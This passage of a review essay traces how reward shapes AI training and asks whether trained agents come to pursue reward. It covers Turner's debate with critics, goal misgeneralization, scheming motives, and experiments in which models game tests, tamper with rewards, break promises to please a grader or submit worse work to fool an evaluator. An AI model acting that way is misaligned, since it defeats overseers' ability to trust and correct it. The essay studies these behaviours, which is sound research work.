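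Propositions can also be about things the agent will never observe. Someone may want a forest to be standing a century after their death. If they think planting trees would raise the chance of this from 0.2 to 0.6, and a standing forest has a desirability of 1, a designer could give them a reward of 0.4 for planting. But if they learn of a beetle that kills young trees, so that planting raises the chance only to 0.25, the reward should fall to 0.05. A fixed reward would keep them planting even though it would now do little to help the forest survive. Hibbard's utility function over a world model addresses the same problem, but the designer has to write it in terms of a particular model, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker's framework lets an agent assess new propositions as it learns new concepts.

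### Norms and roles

Much research on making AI do what people want assumes that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences, and that a system should satisfy those preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) make a broader objection. They think preferences are a poor starting point, because people form them from values and reasons, and a ranking leaves the reasons out. Two people may both prefer that a company not sell a medicine, one because it is dangerous and the other because it is too expensive. If the price falls, only the second has a reason to change their mind, but an assistant that had only the original ranking could not know this. Theories of rational choice also don't restrict which preferences are acceptable, so a consistent wish to defraud one's neighbours meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

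"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024) proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to satisfy human preferences. The people affected should negotiate those norms. For example, a client may want an accountant to hide some income. A good accountant refuses because hiding income isn't part of the job, without weighing the client's wish against the tax office's wish to find the money.

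A designer could turn this norm into a reward by penalising the accountant for hiding income. The penalty would have to come from someone who already understands what counts as hiding, so the reward would record that person's judgement without replacing it. The designer would also have to revise the reward whenever people renegotiated the norm.

People do seem to need to consider which norms they prefer in order to negotiate them, as a defender of preferences could point out, but they can agree without sharing a ranking. A cyclist and a lorry driver can agree on a speed limit for different reasons, and each can keep to it without knowing how the other ranks safety and speed. But the proposal does depend on the negotiation being fair, and many professions have had norms that mainly served their members.

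### Writing the goal in words and training with a reward

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes in ordinary language how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves.

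The Model Spec doesn't assign weights to the values, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that they often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. When instructions conflict, the Spec ranks them by authority. A user can override a default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them, but no user can override the rule against helping to build a bomb.

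OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation." The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves open the method of producing it, which can include reward. In deliberative alignment, one of OpenAI's techniques, a model learns the text of safety rules and practises reasoning about them. A second model that can read the rules then scores the first model's answers, and these scores are the reward in reinforcement learning.

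The reward can therefore be useful in training even if it doesn't express the goal exactly. Suppose a helpful answer scores 1, a refusal scores 0 and helping to build a bomb scores -100. A model that maximised this reward would answer a doubtful request whenever it thought the chance of helping a bomb-maker was less than about 1 in 100. The written rule includes no such threshold. But the reward is still useful if training makes the model reliably refuse dangerous requests, and the developers can still judge the result against the written rule.

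The reward also depends on who or what assigns it. The October revision warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but a judge who likes flattery will give flattering answers a higher reward. Developers can then cite the revision as grounds for calling the flattery a mistake, which they couldn't do if the reward were the only statement of the goal.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Rewarding this response is consistent with the intended rule of helping with lawful requests without lecturing, but it is equally consistent with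 a rule of never discussing ethics. The two rules would lead to different responses only when a user asked whether starting the company was right.

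## Whether agents trained by reward come to pursue it, 2022 to 2026

Training by reward can teach a model the wrong rule. It might also make reward itself the model's goal, as the motivation claim predicts. The can-collecting robot would then press the button that writes 1,000 into its reward register.

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents generally don't try to maximise reward. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. He saw no good reason to expect training to produce such an agent. He thought many researchers had assumed otherwise because textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward. That definition describes the goal of training, which may not be what the trained agent wants.

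### One step of learning

Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the aim of one such method, REINFORCE, as finding the parameters θ (theta) that produce the highest average reward. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the policy. After each action a, the method makes this change:

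θ ← θ + α × R × ∇log π(a)

R is the reward, α (alpha) sets the learning speed, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action. The last term is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises with θ.

Suppose a robot can pick up a can or drive past it, and its whole policy is a single number θ. It picks up the can with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ is 0. For this policy, the last term works out as 1 − p when the robot picks up the can and −p when it drives past. If α is 0.1 and the robot picks up the can for a reward of 2, then

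θ = 0 + 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1

The probability of picking up the next can rises to 0.525. A reward of 4 would have raised it to 0.55, and a reward of −2 would have lowered it to 0.475. If the robot drives past and gets no reward, θ stays the same.

The reward sets the size and direction of the change. The robot is now a formula with 0.1 in it, and nothing in that formula represents the reward of 2. A reward of 4 with half the learning speed would have produced exactly the same robot. Yet training does push towards higher reward, without the robot wanting anything. The robot takes each action half the time, so the average change in θ is 0.05, which is α times the slope of the expected reward.

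A large neural network has billions of parameters and might well represent reward, but the update doesn't require it to. Turner therefore thought of reward as a tool that shapes an agent's habits of thought. For example, someone might go out for pizza thinking that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see their friends. The pizza is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Turner accepted that this could happen and expected intelligent agents to care about reward a little, as some people do.

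On this account, a robot that learned by collecting cans has habits concerned with cans, and these give it no reason to press a reward button when it discovers one. They may even give it a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press again, and it would then collect fewer cans.

Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner argued that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If such a guarantee applied to people, everyone would eventually travel across the world to get the most rewarding drug. He agreed that AIXI, the ideal planner, would take control of its reward channel, but he doubted that real training produces anything like AIXI.

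### Red doors and misplaced coins

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had already distinguished what a system is optimised for from what it optimises in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A bottle cap is designed to keep water in, but it doesn't optimise anything itself. A trained network may be like the cap, or it may search through possible actions for ones that score well on an objective of its own. That objective need only have agreed with the reward during training, so the two may differ in other situations.

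They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward whether it wanted doors or red things. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, it might go to either.

One of the paper's co-authors told Turner that it already contained his basic point. The two views differ, though the difference may be partly one of vocabulary. Hubinger and colleagues still call the expected return an objective, which the learned objective can match or fail to match. Turner thinks reward is closer to a schedule for strengthening habits and shouldn't count as a statement of a goal at all.

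In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the red-door problem in real agents. They used CoinRun, a video game where the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put coins in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

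In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. The agents had learned to treat collecting keys, originally a means to reward, as a goal.

*CoinRun* (2023) indicates how little the coin mattered. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the misplaced coin in 59.13 per cent of tests, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the small difference.

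More varied training largely corrected the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when they placed the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to seek coins wherever they appeared.

These experiments show that a reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns, even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. They are weaker evidence that agents won't pursue reward. The CoinRun agents saw only the screen and could raise their reward in the game only by touching the coin, so they had no way to pursue reward separately from whatever came with it.

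### Networks that watch their own rewards

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a simple training method can produce an agent that responds to reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, and REINFORCE trains it until it always pulls the left one, which gives a reward. The engineers then stop the training and move the reward to the right lever. A simple network keeps pulling the left lever forever, as Turner would expect.

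Suppose a network that can remember its past rewards gets the same training, with the levers swapped often while it learns. After training stops, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times following a swap and then changes to the other, although its parameters stay the same. If the good lever gives a reward three times in four and the bad one once in four, each failure is three times as likely after a swap. If the odds of a swap started at 1 to 200, they rise to 81 to 200 after four failures in a row and 243 to 200 after five, so the network should switch after the fifth.

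This result refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can only produce fixed habits. It is less clear that the network has reward as its goal. It may instead use reward as evidence about which lever is good, as a driver uses a fuel gauge to tell how much fuel is left. The lever experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the agent has no task in it except getting reward.

Turner's argument also fits less well with agents that plan, because predicted reward can guide their choices. Some programs, for example, produce several possible answers, use a learned model to predict the reward for each, and return the one with the highest prediction. But what these agents pursue still depends on what the model has learned, as with the camera pointed at the magic box. Planning would lead the robot to the button only if its model linked reward to the number in the register and not to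 the cans.

Turner conceded that the type of algorithm might matter, especially how much of an agent's thinking is spent searching through options as it acts. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs that resemble the brain, would have preferred to discuss planning agents, which for him include people. He would also have claimed only that such an agent won't necessarily try to maximise its reward, which is much weaker than Turner's prediction and easier to defend.

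### What training selects

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected more generally that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. An agent that understands its situation well tends to earn more reward by choosing actions because they will be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training should gradually favour agents that choose this way.

Suppose 5 of the 100 tests used to score a programming agent are faulty and reject correct code. An agent whose goal is to write correct code passes the other 95, while one whose goal is reward works out what the faulty tests accept and passes all 100.

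Turner replied that selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If the goal in every maze is red, training favours seeking red things as strongly as seeking reward. Christiano answered that this holds only when the reward matches the task perfectly, which it rarely does. Turner also pointed to people, who learn from reward but mostly care about other things, such as their dogs. Christiano thought this was weak evidence, because he doubted that reward alone explains human motives such as the fear of death. Richard Ngo had earlier come to a view similar to Turner's, but he agreed with Christiano that Turner had overstated it.

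Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris reconcile the two sides in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an agent as a collection of patterns of thought. Each pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Very different motives can do equally well under this selection.

An agent might earn the maximum reward because it wants reward, or something close to it, such as keeping its influence over the model that the company finally releases. It might instead want something in the distant future and earn reward in order to be released and bring it about, which is called scheming. A third possibility is that it has a patchwork of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user in conversation and passing the tests in programming, which together happen to earn the maximum. The motives the developers intended are usually not among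 those that earn the most, because rewards have flaws like the five faulty tests.

Besides selection, the outcome depends on which motives the agent started with and how long training lasts. As a rough illustration, suppose each motive's share of the agent's decisions grows in proportion to the reward it earns. The desire to write correct code earns 0.95 a round and the desire for reward earns 1, but the desire for reward begins at odds of 1 to 1,000. It overtakes the other after 135 rounds. If training stops after 50, the odds are only about 13 to 1,000. If the desire for reward starts with no share, it never gains one, which is roughly what Turner meant when he said that reward can strengthen only the thoughts an agent already has.

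Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to run to its limit. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned them more reward. But a general motive, such as wanting reward, has an advantage over a patchwork of special habits when an agent meets a new kind of task. The agent has no habit for that task, but it may know what would be rewarded, so each new task strengthens the general motive a little.

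These motives can produce identical behaviour throughout training and very different behaviour afterwards. Developers could try to tell them apart by credibly offering an agent high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse, since accepting would expose it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such neighbouring motives are at least about as plausible as wanting reward itself.

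The behavioral selection model is more useful for listing an AI's possible motives than for choosing between them. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen says that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motives, which could turn out to be the main cause of what it comes to want.

### Gaming a task and wanting the reward

By 2025, language models, the programs behind chatbots, were often caught cheating on their tasks. A model asked to write a function might just store the answers to the tests. Many people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong.

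He replied in a second essay that they had conflated two things called "reward hacking". One is specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of a task but not its purpose. The other is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. His prediction was only about the second, and nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming.

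The line between reward tampering and specification gaming isn't always sharp. In one case, an AI told to make a function run as fast as possible altered the timer so that it read zero. This is tampering if the timer is part of the reward mechanism, but specification gaming if the timer is more like a camera that supplies the mechanism with information.

Turner's best evidence was a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with mild ones such as flattering the user, and then gave it access to the code for its own reward. It very rarely rewrote the code, which Turner took as support for his view. But nobody had trained the model to edit that code, so the few times it did are also some evidence that gaming one task can lead to tampering with another.

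In the second essay, he withdrew one of his earlier arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, and by the time it learns the concept it will care about other things. That may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, but a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, before it receives its first reward. It may therefore already think about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

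He now considered reward optimisers more likely than he had in 2022, partly for this reason. Models may also have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always chase their reward, and may act it out. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce one by itself, and said what would change his mind. A published result would have to show a model that

- chooses more reward without the finished task over the finished task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied settings;
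- learned to do so from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward;
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

A second, harder test is whether the behaviour comes from reward training or from the stereotype of AI in the text the model has read. One way to find out would be to test a model that had never read about AI.

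### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's written reasoning can't establish whether it pursues reward, because "This will get a higher reward" may express a desire for reward or may just be a loose way of saying that an answer is good. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked instead at how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers.

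Telling a model what the grader likes is unreliable because the model may suspect a test. One model said it would side with users over the grader because graders would reward that. The researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore altered the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbook pages.

In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. A second copy of the same model read documents with the preferences reversed. Either mark works equally well in the language they used. The measure is

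gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

If the rates were 80 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. The documents had to say that the grader and the users wanted different things, because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume users wanted the same.

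The researchers tested four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 programming tests, grew as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

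They then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| What the documents said | Early copy broke its promise | Late copy broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

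The late copy's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Before reading any documents, it already broke the promise at a rate close to the 87 per cent, so the fall to 9 per cent is more telling. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

Some evidence suggests that the method measures something real. An outside group had trained two other models in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the average gap on one style of code from 33 to 86 points in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other, which had shown fewer signs of thinking about reward. The method did less well with a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think the training to please users hadn't fully worked. They also note that the o3 result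 comes from a single run and mostly from short, simple tasks.

Other evidence suggests that recent models represent their graders internally, which the one-number robot could not do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

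None of this meets Turner's first test. Højmark and colleagues gave two of the o3 copies situations designed to bring out reward-seeking, and the models' final actions were aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases, well short of the test's 70 per cent. In one situation, a user asked for a random odd number while stray data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. That answer would earn the reward without completing the task, but the researchers picked the example because it was striking.

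The 87 per cent figure isn't evidence that the model pursued reward, because breaking the promise also finished the task. The opposite condition comes closer to showing this. There, the late copy believed the grader wanted it to keep its promise and leave the task undone, and it did so about nine times in ten. But a model might choose honesty for other reasons, and the early copy also kept its promise about three times in four.

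Turner's requirement that the model influence the signal itself is even harder to meet. In the nearest case the researchers cite, Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. This was an attempt to deceive an evaluator, but a single incident can't show that a model reliably prefers reward.

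The study also defines reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. It includes both models that pursue a high score for its own sake and models that pursue one to keep training from changing their other goals. Both kinds would follow the grader in all of these tests. The rise during training does not settle Turner's second question either. All four o3 copies had first been trained on the same text, so the later training must have made the difference, but it could have done so by strengthening a stereotype about AI that the model had already learned.

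## Reward and prediction in language models, 2020 to 2026

Language models such as o3 learn first by predicting text and only later from reward, which makes them a useful test of the claims that intelligence needs reward and that reward is sufficient to produce it. If prediction alone can produce intelligence, then intelligence doesn't need reward in the strict sense. If reward adds little to what a model has already learned from text, the sufficiency claim explains little about the most capable AI systems.

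### Two kinds of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model goes through an enormous amount of text, mostly by human writers, and gives a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

average of −log P(next word, given the words before it)

This is the average surprise, in the same sense as in the free energy principle. If the text reads "the kettle began to whistle" and the model gives "whistle" a probability of 1/4, its surprise is 2 bits. If training raises the probability to 1/2, the surprise falls to 1 bit. The model's prediction has no effect on what comes next, because the text already exists. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had only this kind of training, yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple programs.

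In the second stage the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for each one. For conversation, the reward often comes from another model that predicts which answers people would prefer. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can check the answer and give 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

average of r(question, answer)

One common method has the model answer each question several times. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training on these scores makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.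 If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

### No goal, no right answer

Sutton thinks pretraining leaves out the most important thing. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to learn what will happen when it acts. After answering, the model can't find out whether its answer was good, because nothing in pretraining defines a good answer ("There's no right thing to say"). In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that gets reward, so an agent can test its beliefs about what to do.

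Many researchers reply that pretraining at least gives a model useful prior knowledge, which it can then improve through experience. Sutton rejects this too, saying that prior knowledge has to be a hint about some truth, and that without a goal there is no truth to hint at. This seems wrong for a model that later receives rewards. If pretraining makes the model likely to try algebra on a certain kind of problem, and a checker later rewards the answers that algebra produces, then the habit was a good hint, even though nothing defined success when the model learned it.

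Sutton made a similar case at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to the Chinese news report *Father of Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, 2026), he praised the usefulness of language models but said they lack goals and rewards, and so can't judge their own behaviour or check facts for themselves. He also said good human data was running out and this approach couldn't generate new knowledge. Much of this is fair as a description of pretraining, but developers had by then been training language models with reward for years.

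Patel first replied in the interview that predicting the next word is itself a goal, and that the model updates when it predicts the word badly. Sutton answered that prediction isn't a substantive goal because it doesn't change the world. He has a point about action, since a system that only predicts has no reason to do one thing rather than another. But he was also arguing about truth, and prediction error does provide a standard there. The text shows whether "whistle" came next, whatever the model predicted. This standard is weak, though, because it measures agreement with what people write. If most writers repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a good predictor will repeat it too.

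In pretraining, the text supplies the right word every time, so the model doesn't have to try different words to find out which one scores well. We could still call low surprise a reward, in which case language models have maximised reward from the start. Patel came close to this when he compared early pretraining to reinforcement learning over a very short horizon. But defining reward this broadly would protect the necessity claim only by making it nearly impossible to refute.

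Patel also pointed out that reward training had given models the goal of solving hard mathematical problems, and that the models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience.

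A user can also give a model a goal by writing it in the prompt. A model asked to find a train arriving before nine can reject one that arrives at 9.14 and keep looking, without receiving any reward. The model passes the test for having a goal in Sutton's 2016 note, because treating it as having one is a useful way to understand it, even though Sutton might say that it is only imitating someone with a goal.

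Sutton told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model. He therefore objects less to prediction than to what language models predict. He wants an agent to predict the consequences of its own actions, and a model in pretraining takes no actions.

### Sharper or broader

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a test that isolated the effect of reward unusually well. Its researchers trained a pretrained model with rewards without first showing it examples of good reasoning. They rewarded the model, R1-Zero, only for correct answers and for setting out its work in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative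 approaches. At one point in training it suddenly started writing "wait" much more often.

Nobody had rewarded these habits separately. They appeared because they helped the model get right answers, which is what the sufficiency claim predicts. But the model had already learned from a lot of text in which people check their work, so reward may only have made an existing habit more common.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. For example, a pretrained model might solve problem A in 5 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent, then after reward training solve A in 80 per cent and B in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 3 to 40 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem,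 the original model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues compared reward-trained models with their pretrained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The reward-trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the pretrained versions solved more when given many. On one set of problems, a large pretrained model solved about 9 per cent more than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. The researchers concluded that reward training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

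They also found that a model could widen its range by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes a similar result from DeepSeek, where small models improved more by imitating R1, R1-Zero's successor, than from the same reward training. R1 had itself learned to reason partly through reward, so the small models' gains also depended indirectly on reward.

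Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds gives credit for luck. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, and found that reward training then helped at every number of attempts. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They also read the pretrained model's solutions to 25 hard school-level problems, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

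*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise found that current methods mostly preserve the range of solutions a model already has. The case of 16 wrong answers may explain this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model never earns a reward on problems just beyond its ability, though it has the most to learn from them. The paper proposes a curriculum to overcome this.

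### New procedures from old parts

It is hard to tell whether a commercial model has learned something new from reward, because its pretraining text is too vast to search for every possible precedent. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a small language and pretraining a model only on it. The language's rules let the model replace certain strings of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The pretraining data presented only one rule at a time. The model then received a reward for reducing a long string to the right letter, but the harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed.

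The model learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a" without the intermediate "bc". The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each, whereas the reward-trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Reward produced these shortcuts, but its success depended heavily on pretraining. The model developed them readily only if its pretraining text often contained several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered through the text helped much less.

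The researchers then tested a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. After reward training, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, given 16 attempts at each. Before the training, it had rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts at each. It also correctly applied one shortcut in 7 of 9 circuits, although its training had never required it.

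Other recent results conflict on whether reward training expands what models can do. *KARL* (2026) reports that it improved agents' performance on tasks with many steps, however many attempts they had, and that the agents made progress on 37.2 per cent of the problems they had previously failed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reward "does not expand" a model's abilities and calls this finding decisive. But that test used only 30 problems, so the fall in success at 64 attempts, from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, amounts to one problem.

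Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the pretrained model can do. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, reward can make it do so more often. If it has the necessary skills but can't combine them, it has to learn how, and if it lacks the skills, it has to acquire them first. Qu has tested this only on artificial tasks with three small models, but the argument makes sense of the conflicting results.

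It also shows a problem with a stronger claim in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), that no later training can bring out an ability the model didn't acquire in pretraining. Its main evidence is that a model learned to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview from only 1,000 worked examples, so the model must already have had most of the ability. That may be true of that model, but Qwen3-4B could hardly ever solve the longer circuits before reward training. The claim holds for Qwen3-4B only if having the parts of an ability counts as having the ability.

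### What the models had achieved by late 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the news site Understanding AI, reported that he found it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month the testing organisation METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that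 take a skilled person 27 hours.

The proof counts against what Sutton said in Shanghai about new knowledge, at least if he meant language models as developers now build them. It doesn't refute the 2021 expectation that imitation alone would limit a system to what people already do, because current models also learn from reward. It also doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed. Sutton could reply that he had already allowed that a language model can have a goal in mathematics, and that a proof checker provides the definite right answer he thinks ordinary conversation lacks. The proof is harder to reconcile with his view that human text is the wrong place to start.

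### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own interactions over months or years, instead of from human data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

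They argue that imitation limits a system to the ideas of its time. An agent that had learned to reason from the texts of 300 years ago might think about physics in Newton's terms. To get beyond Newton's ideas, it would have to make predictions, run experiments and notice when the results didn't match its predictions.

Silver and Sutton make the same criticism of rewards that depend on human judgement. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it can't reward a good idea they don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of the agent's actions. For the recipe, someone could bake the cake and report how it tasted. Other grounded rewards could come from exam results, heart rate, profits or the strength of a new material.

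A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so they suggest letting users guide the choice of reward. A neural network would combine measurements into one number according to what the user wants, then adjust the combination in response to the user's feedback. Suppose a fitness assistant starts with

reward = 0.5 × sleep score + 0.5 × step score

and persuades its user to pace the hall at midnight. The step score rises by 4 and the sleep score falls by 2, so the reward goes up by 1. The user complains of feeling worse, and the network changes the weights to 0.8 for sleep and 0.2 for steps. The same advice would now lower the reward by 0.8. The arrangement resembles Singh and colleagues' simulations, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness and the agent learning from whichever reward serves it best.

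Steven Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind could become extremely capable, but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if a powerful agent would be dangerous under every available combination. The fitness assistant could tamper with the step counter, or force its user to exercise, whatever the weights were. The user's complaints would correct it only while it couldn't prevent them. An agent that planned well enough would foresee the correction and might hide what it was doing.

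Byrnes also thinks language models have an advantage here, because they learn much of their behaviour, including ordinary kindness, from people. An agent that learned only from step counts and heart rates would not have that source.

Byrnes's objection assumes that the agent can outwit the people supervising it. He accepts that developers can keep finding and fixing faults in weaker agents, and Silver and Sutton's proposal is much more convincing for those. His objection doesn't rely on the disputed idea that trained agents come to want reward itself, since an agent that had learned some other unintended goal could also resist correction.

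Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies based on learning from experience. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence. Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed announced theirs, Oak Lab, in July 2026. Cole (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that they believe the world is too big for any system to learn everything about it in advance, so an agent has to keep learning as it runs. They hope eventually to build an agent with a trillion parameters that can learn and plan on 20 watts of power. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab is therefore relying on new algorithms as well as a different source of data.

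In Jin's interview *A Conversation with Sutton* (2026), Sutton suggested giving agents an internal reward for learning progress. He thinks such a reward operates in babies as they move from one toy to the next.

Neither company has yet shown whether experience can replace human text. An agent built without human text that was as generally capable as current language models would be far better evidence for the sufficiency claim than AlphaZero, whose designers gave it the rules of its games.
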